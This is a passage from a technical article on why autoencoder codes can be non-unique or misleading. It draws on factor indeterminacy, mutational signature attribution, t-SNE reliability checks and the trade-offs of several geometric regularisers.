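2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the test result from the code.
3. Choose a new code that looks promising or that the model is uncertain about.
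4. Decode the new code and test the result.

Suppose (0, 1) does well in a test and the encoder gives it the code +0.707. The model will predict good results near +0.707, but the test won't inform its predictions near −0.707, although the result is equally relevant to both arms. The search may therefore be slow to try the left arm. But ambiguity does less harm here than in a scatter plot. Researchers test every candidate they decode, so a misleading code may waste some experiments but won't lead anyone to believe in a candidate that doesn't work.

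### Prediction and evidence

One objection is that a code is simply the encoder's output, as Bengio and colleagues define it, and was never meant to be a fact about its observation. Under this definition, a scatter plot shows the code correctly.

Codes that people use only for prediction don't need to be unique to be trustworthy. A classifier that predicts whether a molecule is toxic needs codes that carry information about toxicity and an encoder that treats new molecules the same way as the training ones. If the classifier is accurate on new molecules, it doesn't matter much whether other codes would have worked equally well.

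Even so, the classifier may be overconfident about some observations. Suppose that everything on the right arm of the parabola is toxic and everything on the left arm is safe. The observation (0.01, 1) and an observation exactly on the right arm both have the code 0.712, so a classifier that receives only the code must give them the same probability of being toxic. But if the data have noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each coordinate and both arms are equally common, the observation on the arm is almost certainly toxic, while the one at (0.01, 1) has only about a 59% probability of being toxic. The classifier's developers can detect this overconfidence if they have enough labelled observations near the axis.

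A biologist who sees two groups of dots on a chart and concludes that there are two families of proteins usually has no labels to check against. A consistent encoder isn't enough to support this conclusion, because the conclusion is about proteins. Defining a code as the encoder's output makes the chart correct, but it also removes the reason to believe the chart shows anything about proteins.

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for almost a century. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the dispute to Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence, or g, the single common factor he used to explain people's scores on many tests. Wilson pointed out in a review that several different sets of values could serve as g.

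In Spearman's model, each test score is a multiple of g plus a factor unique to that test. With p tests, each person has p scores but p + 1 unknown factors, so the scores can't determine the factors even if we know the multiples exactly. The model is linear and gives one best estimate of g for each person. But infinitely many other sets of values satisfy all the model's assumptions, and they can rank the same people differently.

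The size of the problem depends on how well the tests measure g. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that g splits into a part that the scores determine and a part that they leave arbitrary. Let ρ be the correlation between g and its best estimate, and scale g to have variance 1. The determined part then has variance ρ² and the arbitrary part has variance 1 − ρ². Reversing the sign of the arbitrary part gives another valid set of values, and the correlation between the two sets is

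ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

With five tests that each correlate at 0.6 with g, ρ² is 0.74, so two equally valid sets of intelligence scores could correlate at only 0.48. With 50 such tests, this minimum correlation rises to 0.93. Piaggio also showed that the arbitrary part of the scores vanishes as the number of tests grows, and Peeters shows that the same holds in models with several common factors.

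Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the arbitrary part is ordinary uncertainty, which researchers can handle by reporting a probability distribution for each person. Maraun disagreed in 1996, and Peeters also thinks that the distribution restates the problem without solving it. Both sides agree that a single number leaves something out, and this matters more than their disagreement to someone deciding whether to rely on one person's score. The example also shows that even a uniquely best code can provide little information about its supposed cause.

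Peeters's result about large numbers of tests is encouraging for images, which have thousands of pixels. But it is about linear models, and the added measurements must carry information about the common factors. For instance, giving the parabola extra coordinates that are always zero would leave all its ties in place.

### How common near-ties are

Exact ties, where an observation has two or more equally good codes, give little reason to distrust a representation, because the set of observations that have them has volume zero. Near-ties give more reason. Nobody has counted them in a trained autoencoder, but cancer researchers have counted them in a simpler kind of code.

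Processes such as smoking, sunlight and faulty DNA repair each tend to cause particular types of mutation. Researchers usually distinguish 96 types by combining the six possible substitutions of one DNA letter for another with the 16 possible pairs of neighbouring letters. A mutational signature lists the proportions in which one process produces these types. *Attribution* means estimating how many of a tumour's mutations came from each of a set of known signatures. The tumour's counts of the 96 types are the observation, the estimated numbers are its code, and the decoder adds up the signatures in those amounts.

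This decoder is linear, so each tumour normally has only one best attribution. Jiang, Wu and Rozen (2025), in *Benchmarking 13 tools for mutational signature attribution*, investigated how many others are nearly as good. For each of 75 stomach cancers, they tried every combination of the 20 signatures that an earlier study had found in such tumours, over a million combinations. They considered a combination adequate if it reproduced the tumour's counts with a cosine similarity above 0.969, the median for published attributions of real tumours. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match in proportions.

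The median tumour had 11,189 adequate combinations. Many of them included signatures that accounted for hardly any mutations, so Jiang and colleagues also tried requiring each signature to account for at least 3% of the mutations. Even then, 61 of the 75 tumours had more than one adequate combination, and the average number was 447. Another 11 had none, which suggests that the 3% rule also excludes some real signatures.

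They then simulated 100 stomach cancers with known signatures. For 99 of them, some wrong combination matched the counts better than the true one. With the 3% rule, the best match was correct for only 13. Each mutation is partly random, so a process doesn't produce mutations in exactly its usual proportions, and a wrong combination can fit the deviations. So choosing the best code would usually give a wrong answer, even though there is only one best code.

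These counts depend on a fairly generous definition of "adequate". They also don't carry over to autoencoders, because a decoder for faces has learned its own curved manifold, while cancer researchers use a fixed list of signatures, some of which resemble mixtures of others. But the simulations undermine the idea that near-ties are harmless because one code always fits slightly better. When the difference in fit is smaller than the noise, it is weak evidence about which code is better.

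### Checking a code by changing the input

The third premise is that the encoder gives no sign of other good codes. A user could look for such a sign by changing the observation slightly and encoding it again. If the code changes a lot, there is probably a distant code that is almost as good.

With an accurate encoder for the parabola, this works at (0.01, 1), where a small step to the left sends the code to the other arm. But the check can miss a tie in at least two ways:

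- **The encoder switches in the wrong place.** Suppose that it switches arms at a horizontal position of −0.1 instead of 0. Then (0, 1) gets the code +0.707, and changes smaller than 0.1 barely affect it, although the observation is exactly tied.
- **The change is in the wrong direction.** In a space of 12,288 dimensions, a random change barely moves an observation in any particular direction. To cross a tie 0.01 away, a typical random change would have to be more than 100 times that long.

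If an encoder lays a circle out along a line, the check can also raise a false alarm at the break, even if the observation there has only one nearest point. The alarm is still useful because the break separates similar observations on a chart.

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) presents a check of this kind for t-SNE and UMAP, two popular tools for charting complicated data. These tools have no encoder or decoder. They draw each observation as a dot, then move the dots to reduce a loss function that is generally lower when similar observations are close together.

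Liu and colleagues tested how a single dot behaves by adding one observation to a finished chart, keeping the other dots still, and looking for the position with the lowest loss. Their data came from two overlapping clouds of points. As they moved the new observation in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other, its dot jumped between clusters at 47% to 48% of the way. Around that point, the loss had two low points far apart, like the two best codes on the parabola. The chart therefore showed two separate clusters where the data overlapped.

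The same thing happened with photographs. Liu and colleagues used t-SNE to chart the internal features of a network trained to recognise ten categories, such as deer and trucks. The chart's neat clusters included images that were ambiguous to the network, as well as some photographs of textures from another collection that belonged to none of the categories. A reader of the chart would have thought that all these images clearly belonged in their clusters.

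The *perturbation score* measures how far a dot moves when its observation changes by a moderate amount. It uses the directions in which the data vary most, which avoids the problem of random directions. In three clusters, a misplaced texture image had a higher score than an ordinary image about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the other methods tested reached 70%. The score is therefore a useful warning but far from reliable. Computing it took 35 seconds per image on a laptop, or about half a second with approximations.

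Some researchers check uniqueness by training a model several times. *Compact representation of transonic airfoil buffet flows with observable-augmented machine learning* (2025) has an appendix on the "uniqueness of latent representation" that compares three autoencoders trained from different random starting points on simulations of air flowing over an airfoil. All three arranged the codes in a similar two-winged shape. This is good evidence that the overall shape isn't an accident of one run, but an input could still have two equally good codes. For example, if three runs all learned the same parabola, (0, 1) would have two best codes in each run.

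### Reporting every solution

Hauschultz and colleagues' statement that any analysis of the codes can mislead is broader than the argument supports. Suppose a data set has 1,000 observations near the parabola, ten of them nearly tied. Switching all ten codes from +0.707 to −0.707 would change the average code by only 0.014. A conclusion about the average would probably still hold, but a conclusion about one of the ten observations might not.

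The direct way to find out which conclusions survive is to compute all the good solutions and repeat the analysis with each. Laursen and Hobolth (2021), in *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions*, took the first step for mutational signatures. Researchers discover signatures by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table M of mutation counts by a product:

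M ≈ PE

Each column of P is a signature, and each column of E gives the number of mutations each signature contributed to one patient's tumour. None of the entries can be negative. The method learns P and E together, which is like learning a decoder and its codes together.

Other pairs can give exactly the same product. As a simplified example, suppose there are two types of mutation, which process 1 produces in proportions of 80% and 20%, and process 2 in proportions of 20% and 80%. A patient with 10 mutations from process 1 and 90 from process 2 has 26 of the first type and 74 of the second. But if process 1 produced only the first type and process 2 only the second, the same patient would have 26 mutations from process 1 and 74 from process 2. Both solutions reproduce this patient's data exactly, and can do the same for many other patients at once, but process 1's share of this patient's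 mutations is 10% in the first solution and 26% in the second.

In general, for any invertible matrix A, the pair PA and A⁻¹E has the same product as P and E. The set of feasible solutions contains every such pair without negative entries. Laursen and Hobolth explore it by random sampling:

1. Take one signature and mix it with another, chosen at random. The mixture is (1 − λ) times the first signature plus λ times the second, and λ can be negative.
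2. Calculate the range of λ for which no entry of P or E becomes negative.
3. Draw λ at random from this range, and adjust E so that the product stays the same.
4. Repeat this for every signature, again and again, while recording the smallest and largest value of each entry. Stop when these ranges no longer grow.

The result is a range for every number in the solution. For 21 breast cancers, the ranges were small, and almost zero with five or more signatures. For 24 lung cancers, they were larger and grew with the number of signatures. A researcher who saw only one solution for each data set could not tell that the breast signatures were much better determined.

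Laursen and Hobolth also found that non-uniqueness can look like poor reproducibility. They simulated 100 new versions of the breast cancer data and factorised each one. The signatures varied much more when each factorisation had its own random starting points than when they all shared the same ones. Much of the variation therefore came from the choice among equally good solutions rather than from noise in the data.

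These sets differ from ties in an autoencoder because the signatures change along with the codes. But autoencoder results could be reported the same way if someone found a computationally practical way to search for all the acceptable codes. Since 1971, chemists have computed sets of feasible solutions for a similar problem, separating mixtures into pure substances. Sawall, Andersons and colleagues, in *Sampling-based computation of the sets of feasible solutions and feasible bands*, build on Laursen and Hobolth's method to handle noisy data.

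Laursen and Hobolth left open whether different solutions in the set would lead to different conclusions about cancer. Wide ranges don't settle this, because a conclusion may not depend on the numbers that vary.

### Failures and their causes

As of December 2026, no published study appears to show a scientific conclusion failing because an autoencoder returned one of several equally good codes. The misleading t-SNE clusters, which Liu and colleagues traced to two competing positions for the same dot, have the most similar mechanism. The other close cases come from cancer research.

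Jiang and colleagues criticise a study of lung tumours in people who had never smoked. The study attributed some mutations in nearly half of the tumours to a signature called SBS3, which results from a particular defect in DNA repair. But the study's own separate test detected that defect in only 16%, and an earlier study had found SBS3 in 8% of lung tumours of the most common type in never-smokers. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study that found the signature of ultraviolet light in kidney, liver and muscle cells, which sunlight doesn't reach. Near-ties could explain both results, since a wrong signature often improves the fit, but so could the tendency of some software to add small amounts of irrelevant signatures.

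In *Mutational signature-based classification uncovers emerging oral cancer subtypes with distinct molecular patterns*, the choice of attribution clearly affected a result. The researchers had grouped patients by signatures learned from their own data. When they converted these to standard signatures with one program, the groups changed, mainly because the program, which assumes that a signature called SBS5 is present in every tissue, attributed many mutations to it. A second program, given the same eight standard signatures, attributed less to SBS5 and restored the groups. The first program's assumption had determined which of the possible attributions it produced, and the researchers noticed only because they had another grouping to compare with.

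Other failures look similar but have different causes. In t-SNE, the perplexity setting controls roughly how many neighbours each observation has. Liu and colleagues found that a perplexity of 3 split data on 421 mouse stem cells into many spurious small clusters, while values of 20 or 25 reduced the problem. A better setting can fix the spurious clusters, but not the ambiguity of an observation halfway between two groups.

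Models of brain activity can fail because their decoders aren't injective. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, studied models that describe the firing of many neurons by a few latent numbers changing over time. If the decoder gives the same output for several codes, training can produce latent activity that improves the reconstruction but corresponds to nothing in the brain. This non-uniqueness doesn't depend on an observation's distance from the manifold. Versteeg and colleagues instead used an approximately injective decoder. On simulated recordings, where they knew the true latent system, it recovered that system more faithfully than the usual decoders.

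Differences between training runs can also change a conclusion. *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers* (2026) uses autoencoders to compress simulations of fluid flowing past a cylinder, then searches for an equation that describes how the codes change over time. The search proposes equations and then adjusts their constants. To pass, an equation must keep the codes within bounds and reproduce the size and frequency of their oscillations, among other tests.

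| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Equation passed before adjustment | Equation passed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 3 code numbers | 5.6% | No | No |
| Shallow, 4 code numbers | 5.4% | No | No |
| Deep, 3 code numbers | 4.8% | Yes | No |
| Deep, 4 code numbers | 4.6% | No | No |
| Shallow, 3 code numbers, trained separately | 5.8% | Yes | Yes |

The autoencoder with the largest reconstruction error was the only one that led to an acceptable final equation. The autoencoder in the first row had the same architecture but did not lead to one. A researcher who had trained only this autoencoder might have concluded that the flow has no simple equation. The autoencoders arranged the same flow differently in their latent spaces, and the search could find a good equation for only one arrangement. As far as the experiment shows, ties played no part in this.

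## Training for unique codes and what it costs

Researchers can try to prevent ambiguous codes during training instead of checking for them afterwards. Hauschultz and colleagues turned their reach test into a regulariser, a term added to the training loss that favours decoders whose training observations pass the test. Other methods penalise curvature, make the decoder preserve lengths, or force the encoder to invert the decoder exactly. These methods provide different guarantees, and most of them allow ties.

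### The reach regulariser

An observation x passes the test if its reconstruction error is smaller than the pointwise normal reach at its reconstruction. The regulariser gives each training observation the penalty

Softplus(‖f(g(x)) − x‖ − r̂), where Softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ)

Here r̂ is the estimated pointwise normal reach at f(g(x)), from the same sampling search as in the test. The decoder then minimises

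Σₙ ‖f(g(xₙ)) − xₙ‖² + λ Σₙ penalty(xₙ)

and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts against the squared error.

Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU function. It equals 0.69 when the error and the reach are the same, 2.13 when the error is larger by 2, and 0.13 when the reach is larger by 2. With ReLU, an observation would stop contributing as soon as it passed. Hauschultz and colleagues tried this and found training was less stable. With Softplus, observations that already pass still push the decoder towards a smaller error or a larger reach.

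The encoder trains on the reconstruction error alone, probably because an encoder trained on the penalty could lower it by choosing worse codes. For the parabola decoder f(z) = (z, z²) and the observation (0, 1), the code 0.707 has the smallest error and a penalty of 0.69. The code 1 has a larger error but a penalty of only 0.64, because the reach is also larger there.

The decoder can reduce the penalty by fitting the training data more closely, which lowers the error, or by becoming flatter and moving separate parts of the manifold away from each other, which raises the reach. A closer fit isn't always better. A curve that winds through every training observation has zero error, so all of them pass even if the reach is tiny, but new observations that land between the windings may fail. Softplus discourages such curves to some extent, because the penalty is still 0.69 with zero error and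 almost no reach, compared with 0.009 for a gentle curve with an error of 0.3 and a reach of 5.

### What flattening costs

Suppose the data are points (x, x²) with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the decoder is f(z) = (z, az²). The decoder's curve has reach 1/(2a), so reducing a from 1 to ½ doubles the reach from 0.5 to 1. If the encoder returns x as the code, the error at x is (1 − a)x², and its mean square is (1 − a)²/5. The table gives the average penalty and the resulting loss per observation.

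| a | Reach | Mean squared error | Average penalty | Loss with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.318 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.162 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

An encoder that finds the nearest point would have slightly smaller errors in the second and third rows.

With a = 1, the decoder reproduces every observation exactly, so they all pass the test, but the regulariser still pushes towards a flatter curve. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest near a = 0.1, where the curve is almost a straight line, but with λ = 0.1 it is lowest at about a = 0.99.

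At a = 0, the decoder is linear and every possible observation has a unique best code, but the decoder can no longer reproduce the curve. It outputs height 0 for every observation, although the true heights range from 0 to 1. Shifting the line up to height ⅓ would reduce the mean squared error from 0.2 to 0.089, but every observation would still get the same height.

Flattening can also hide an ambiguity that is really there. With a = 1, the observation (0, 1) is tied between the two arms of the parabola. With a = ½, its squared error is

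z² + (z²/2 − 1)² = 1 + z⁴/4

so its only best code is 0. Its smallest possible error has risen from 0.866 to 1. If (0, 1) is a noisy measurement of a point on the original parabola, it probably came from one of the two arms, and nothing in the measurement favours either. The flatter decoder gives it a single code in the middle, which is a poor description of both possibilities. A unique best code is therefore only as trustworthy as the decoder that defines it.

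### Results on an arc and on handwritten digits

Hauschultz and colleagues first tried the regulariser on their noisy points along a circular arc. They trained the autoencoder for 100 epochs (passes through the data) without it and then for 2,000 iterations with it. The decoder's curve became much smoother, and almost all the points were within the estimated reach. The underlying arc was smooth, so in this case the smoother curve was also closer to the true one.

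The second experiment used 5,000 randomly chosen 784-pixel images of the handwritten digits 2, 4 and 8 from MNIST. The text describes a two-dimensional code, but the listed layers narrow from 784 units to 10. The code probably had ten numbers, because Hauschultz and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the codes in two dimensions, and two-number codes could have been plotted directly.

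Hauschultz and colleagues trained this network for 5,000 epochs without the regulariser, then for 200 with it. The share of images that passed the test rose considerably, and the reconstruction error rose slightly. The paper plots the shares but doesn't give percentages in the text. The codes also moved very little, which they took as a sign that the model had kept most of its expressive power. This is weak evidence because, in the parabola example, the encoder returns the same code x for every value of a, including 0, where the decoder has lost the curve entirely. The small change in reconstruction error is better evidence that the model remained expressive.

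Hauschultz and colleagues describe the images that pass as "known to have a unique representation", which is too strong because sampling can only overestimate the reach. The overestimate may be worse after regularisation, because the decoder has been trained to make the estimate large and could do so partly by bending in places that the search tends to miss. They report no separate results for new images and no comparison with simpler ways of smoothing a decoder, such as penalising large weights. The experiment therefore shows that the regulariser increases the estimated reach, but not whether it reduces near-ties.

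The method also requires a lot of computation. Every update needs a new search around each reconstruction, the decoder's Jacobian there, and the derivatives of both with respect to the decoder's weights. For the celebrity-face model, the Jacobians for one batch of 128 images would have about 200 million entries, or 0.8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, not counting what training must store to differentiate them. Hauschultz and colleagues considered the reach estimator too slow to regularise large models. Hauschultz writes in the dissertation summary that the setup is "too expensive to employ for non-toy datasets". Neither work gives running times.

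### What cheaper constraints guarantee

Several other constraints on autoencoders are less demanding and seem like they would make codes unique. The table shows what each one ensures if training satisfies it exactly, with the reach condition for comparison.

| Constraint | What it ensures | Can observations off the decoder manifold still have several best codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Error below the exact pointwise normal reach | One nearest point, if the error is perpendicular to the manifold | Not those that meet the condition, if the decoder is injective |
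| Limited curvature | No sharp bends | Yes |
| Decoder preserves lengths locally | Short movements of the code and the output are equally long | Yes |
| Encoder inverts the decoder | Different codes have different outputs | Yes |
| Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder | Different observations on the data manifold have different codes | Yes |

Penalties that fix the coordinates of linear autoencoders have a different purpose, because a linear decoder has no ties between different points.

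### Curvature penalties

Lee describes a penalty on how fast the manifold's tangent directions turn. It uses the matrix

T = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

which keeps the part of a vector that lies along the manifold. For a curve, the penalty at each point works out as 2κ², where κ is the curvature, or one divided by the radius of curvature. At the bottom of the parabola f(z) = (z, az²), this is 8 for a = 1 and 2 for a = ½. Relabelling the codes does not change it, so the decoder can't lower the penalty merely by stretching its latent space.

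This penalty can reduce ties caused by sharp bends, but it does not penalise narrow gaps. On the circle of radius 10 with a piece missing, the penalty is 0.02 everywhere, however narrow the gap or small the reach. It is also averaged over the codes of the training data, so a sharp bend in a region with few data adds little to the penalty. Unlike the reach regulariser, it does not depend on how far the observations lie from the bend.

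Penalising curvature takes less computation than penalising reach, because curvature depends only on the decoder near one code and doesn't require a search for distant parts of the manifold. The method still requires the full Jacobian, but it estimates the rest from products with random vectors. Lee writes that one random vector per estimate is enough in practice.

Some so-called curvature penalties don't measure the curvature of the decoder manifold. Takhanov, Abylkairov and Tezekbayev (2023), in *Autoencoders for a Manifold Learning Problem with a Jacobian Rank Constraint*, compare three versions. The first, from earlier work, measures how much adding noise to an observation changes the encoder's Jacobian. The encoder g(x, y) = x has a constant Jacobian, so this penalty is zero even when the decoder traces a parabola. The second measures the same change for the whole autoencoder's Jacobian,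 and the third measures how far the autoencoder's output departs from a straight-line prediction. Both detect the parabola's bend.

Takhanov and colleagues were not trying to remove ties. Where an observation has several nearest points, they write, one can choose any of them.

### Decoders that preserve lengths

A decoder is a local isometry if moving the code a short distance always moves the output the same distance, which means its Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I. This makes distances on a chart of the codes easier to interpret, but it does not make the codes unique.

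The circle decoder f(z) = (cos z, sin z) meets the condition exactly, because its derivative (−sin z, cos z) always has length one. Yet for an input at the centre of the circle, every code gives the same reconstruction error, because all points on the circle are equally far away. A parabola also meets the condition if the code measures distance along the curve. When the code is a single number, the condition fixes only how fast the output moves along the curve as the code changes, so the curve can have any shape.

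With two or more code numbers, the condition does restrict the manifold's shape. Lee explains that the manifold then has no intrinsic curvature, meaning curvature that can be detected by measuring distances within the surface. A decoder that preserves lengths can roll up a flat sheet but cannot bend it into part of a sphere. The rolled-up sheet still has ties, for instance halfway between two layers.

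Couéraud, Sunkara and Schütte (2025), in *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization*, discuss a stronger condition and a weaker one:

- **Preserving all distances.** The stronger penalty compares the distance between every pair of codes with the distance between their outputs. If it uses straight-line distances and the codes fill the whole latent space, a decoder that satisfies it exactly must be flat. Every observation then has one best code, but the decoder can no longer represent any curve.
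- **Preserving angles.** The weaker penalty asks only that the decoder stretch all directions equally at each code, so that JᵀJ = c(z)I for some positive function c. With two code numbers, this allows a sphere with one point missing. At the centre of that sphere, all codes are tied.

Even these penalties were hard to test. Couéraud and colleagues got different values from repeated runs with the same random seeds, and averaging over several runs took too much computation, even with access to H100 processors.

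*Isometric Autoencoders* (2020) adds a condition on the encoder, which should project each observation onto the decoder manifold and then invert the decoder. This definition of the best encoder presupposes that the projection is unique. The training penalty enforces a consequence of the definition for the derivatives of the encoder and decoder. It encourages the encoder to behave correctly close to the manifold, but it does not remove ties farther away, where an observation can have more than one nearest point on the manifold.

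Preserving lengths exactly can also require a much longer code. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues discuss this in a 2026 paper on an alternative. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder with Injectivity Guarantee*, cite Nash's embedding theorem, which concerns smooth maps that preserve all lengths within a manifold. To guarantee such a map for any bounded k-dimensional manifold without edges, the number n of latent dimensions has to satisfy

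k(k + 1)/2 ≤ n ≤ k(3k + 11)/2

For k = 10, the required number of latent dimensions is between 55 and 205. For k = 26, the lowest estimate for the ImageNet photographs, it is between 351 and 1,157. These are worst cases. A rolled-up flat sheet, for example, needs only two. If the latent space has fewer dimensions than the manifold needs, no autoencoder can satisfy the condition everywhere, so training produces a compromise that depends on where the data are densest.

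Another drawback can appear when people use the codes for another task. In *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics*, Osipov (2026) compressed simulation snapshots, each with 1,024 numbers, of a substance that drifts, spreads and reacts. Osipov trained autoencoders with different penalties, stopped each at about the same reconstruction error, and then trained a second network to predict how the codes change over time. The table shows how each method changed the relative error of long predictions, averaged over 32 pairs of runs, one with the method and one without.

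| Method | Change in mean error, percentage points | Change in largest error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Length preservation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Curvature penalty | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Equal stretching in random directions | +2.8 | +3.5 |
| Perpendicular weights in one decoder layer | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The first three penalties made the decoder smoother but the predictions worse. Osipov suggests that the penalties arranged the codes in a way that made their motion harder to learn. The experiment covers one physical system and one autoencoder architecture, so the same penalties may help elsewhere. But it shows that two representations can have the same reconstruction error without being equally useful.

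### Encoders that exactly invert the decoder

Otto, Macchio and Rowley (2023), in *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder in which decoding a code and encoding the result always returns the original code:

g(f(z)) = z for every z

The guarantee comes from the architecture, so it holds throughout training and for all new data. Adriaens, Bainier and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulated Constrained Autoencoders for Context-Dependent Manifold Learning*, explain how it works. Each decoder layer has a matching encoder layer:

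- Decoder layer: Φσ₊(z) + β
- Encoder layer: σ₋(Ψᵀ(x − β))

The two layers share the vector β, the functions σ₊ and σ₋ undo each other, and the weight matrices satisfy ΨᵀΦ = I. Passing the decoder layer's output into the encoder layer gives

σ₋(Ψᵀ(Φσ₊(z) + β − β)) = σ₋(σ₊(z)) = z

Each pair of layers cancels in turn, from the outermost to the innermost, until only the original code is left.

The decoder must then be injective. If two codes had the same output, the encoder would have to map that output to both codes, which a function can't do. This rules out duplicate codes, code dimensions that don't affect the output, and self-crossings in the decoder manifold. Every observation that lies exactly on the manifold has one best code, and the encoder returns it. Encoding and decoding a reconstruction again doesn't change it, because f(g(f(g(x)))) = f(g(x)).

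The constraint doesn't affect ties off the manifold. The decoder f(z) = (z, z²) and the encoder g(x, y) = x satisfy it, since encoding (z, z²) gives z. The observation (0, 1) still has two best codes, but the encoder returns 0, which is neither of them. The constraint also allows large errors at observations with a single best code. For (2, 0), the encoder returns 2, which decodes to (2, 4), an error of 4. The best code is about 0.835, with an error of 1.36.

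Otto and colleagues allow this on purpose, because the nearest point can be the wrong choice for predicting motion. They give the example of a system with two variables:

dx₁/dt = 0.1x₁(1 − x₁²)

dx₂/dt = 10(x₁² − x₂)

The second variable changes much faster than the first, so the system moves almost vertically to a curve close to the parabola and then slowly along it. From (0.01, 1), it soon gets close to (0.01, 0). The code with the smallest reconstruction error is 0.712, far along the parabola's right arm, but 0.01 is the useful code for prediction. The difference between the simplified model and the true motion shrinks roughly as e^(−10t) if the model starts from the vertical projection, but only as e^(−0.2t) if it starts from the nearest point, so in the second case more than a third of the difference remains after five units of time.

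The direction of projection matters even when the manifold is nearly right. Otto and colleagues replaced the true curve with the slightly different (x, 0.95x² + 0.05) and projected the system's velocities onto it. Perpendicular projection made the stable resting states unstable and the unstable one stable, while vertical projection left each state's stability unchanged. A code can therefore be unique and have the smallest error, yet still misrepresent how the system behaves.

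To measure the constraint's drawbacks, Adriaens and colleagues trained ten constrained and ten ordinary autoencoders on each of two simulated systems, a 16-part pendulum and Lorenz96, a simple 36-variable model of the atmosphere.

| System and quantity | Ordinary autoencoder, error | Constrained autoencoder, error |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, position | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Pendulum, velocity | 2.25 | 0.22 |
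| Lorenz96, position | 0.177 | 0.468 |
| Lorenz96, velocity | 18.6 | 0.65 |

The constraint greatly improved the velocities and made no real difference to the pendulum's positions, but it more than doubled the average position error on Lorenz96. Those Lorenz96 results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the constrained model. Encoding and decoding a second time changed the constrained reconstructions by about 0.00001, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary ones. The constrained model's position error on Lorenz96 fell to 0.079 when Adriaens and colleagues let β and the σ functions depend on known properties of the system, such as the lengths of the pendulum's parts.

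### The Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder

Zhan and colleagues studied a different failure, in which distant parts of the data manifold get the same or nearly the same codes. When they trained ordinary autoencoders on 20 points from a V-shaped curve, the codes from the two arms overlapped. The decoder then has to change very sharply between neighbouring codes to keep the arms apart. If it can't, training gets stuck with a large error.

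The Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder adds three penalties to the reconstruction error. It measures the distance between two observations along the data manifold, and estimates this distance from a network linking neighbouring observations.

1. The distance between two codes should be more than ε times the distance between the observations, for observations at least δ apart.
2. The distance between two codes should not exceed the distance between the observations. Without this penalty, the encoder could satisfy the first one by multiplying all its codes by a large number.
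3. For a short movement of the code, the decoder should stretch or shrink the distance by a factor between 1/κ and κ.

Zhan and colleagues prove that a continuous encoder on a closed, bounded data manifold is injective exactly when, for every δ > 0, some ε > 0 satisfies the first condition. The guarantee in the paper's title therefore requires the condition to hold for all pairs of points on the manifold, but training checks only pairs from the data and may not bring the penalty to zero.

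Even when all three penalties are zero, an observation off the data manifold can have several equally good codes. If the data lie on a parabola and the code measures distance along it, all three penalties are zero, even with κ = 1, but the observation (0, 1) is equally close to both arms. The method makes the encoder give different codes to different observations on the manifold, and (0, 1) is not on it.

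The third penalty needs far fewer latent dimensions than exact length preservation. For any bounded k-dimensional manifold without edges, 2k dimensions are enough for some value of κ. For k = 10, that means 20 dimensions, while exact preservation could require at least 55. However, the third penalty allows some distortion of distances, and the theorem does not specify how large κ has to be.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, with a strip cut out. The mean squared error was 0.00009, compared with 0.041 for an ordinary autoencoder. On average, 96% of an observation's nearest neighbours along the sheet were still among its nearest neighbours in the latent space, compared with 52% for the ordinary autoencoder. The error also fell by more than half on images of a rotated handwritten 3. A penalty can therefore lower the reconstruction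 error if it steers training away from a poor solution. Hauschultz and colleagues assumed otherwise when they wrote that their regulariser slightly raised the error "as any regularization would".

Training on 1,500 points of the Swiss roll took 171 seconds, compared with 136 for the ordinary autoencoder. The method limited the extra time partly by computing the Jacobian for only a tenth of each batch. The table of distances between observations is a greater obstacle for large data sets, because its size grows with the square of the number of observations. For the roughly 1.3 million training photographs in ImageNet, the table would take up more than six terabytes at 32-bit precision. Zhan and colleagues suggest computing distances only within a subset and using each observation's nearest neighbour in the subset as a stand-in.

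## Different coordinates for the same learned manifold

Even if an observation has only one best code, the numbers in that code depend on the coordinates the model happened to learn. Take any invertible function h on the latent space. Replace the encoder g with h∘g, which encodes an observation and then applies h, and replace the decoder f with f∘h⁻¹, which undoes h before decoding. The reconstruction of any observation x is then

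f(h⁻¹(h(g(x)))) = f(g(x))

which is what it was before. The reconstruction error doesn't change either, and the decoder manifold stays in place, along with any ties. But the codes can change a great deal.

For example, suppose three observations have the codes A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 1). The nearest code to A is C, at distance 1. Now let h stretch the second axis tenfold, so that C becomes (0, 10) while A and B don't move. The nearest code to A is now B. From a scatter plot, a reader might conclude that A belongs with C in the first case and with B in the second, although both models reconstruct all three observations identically.

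In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model from scratch on measurements of gene activity in cells. The clusters were similar across runs, but the distances between them changed considerably. A biologist couldn't safely conclude from the distances in a single run that two types of cell are closely related.

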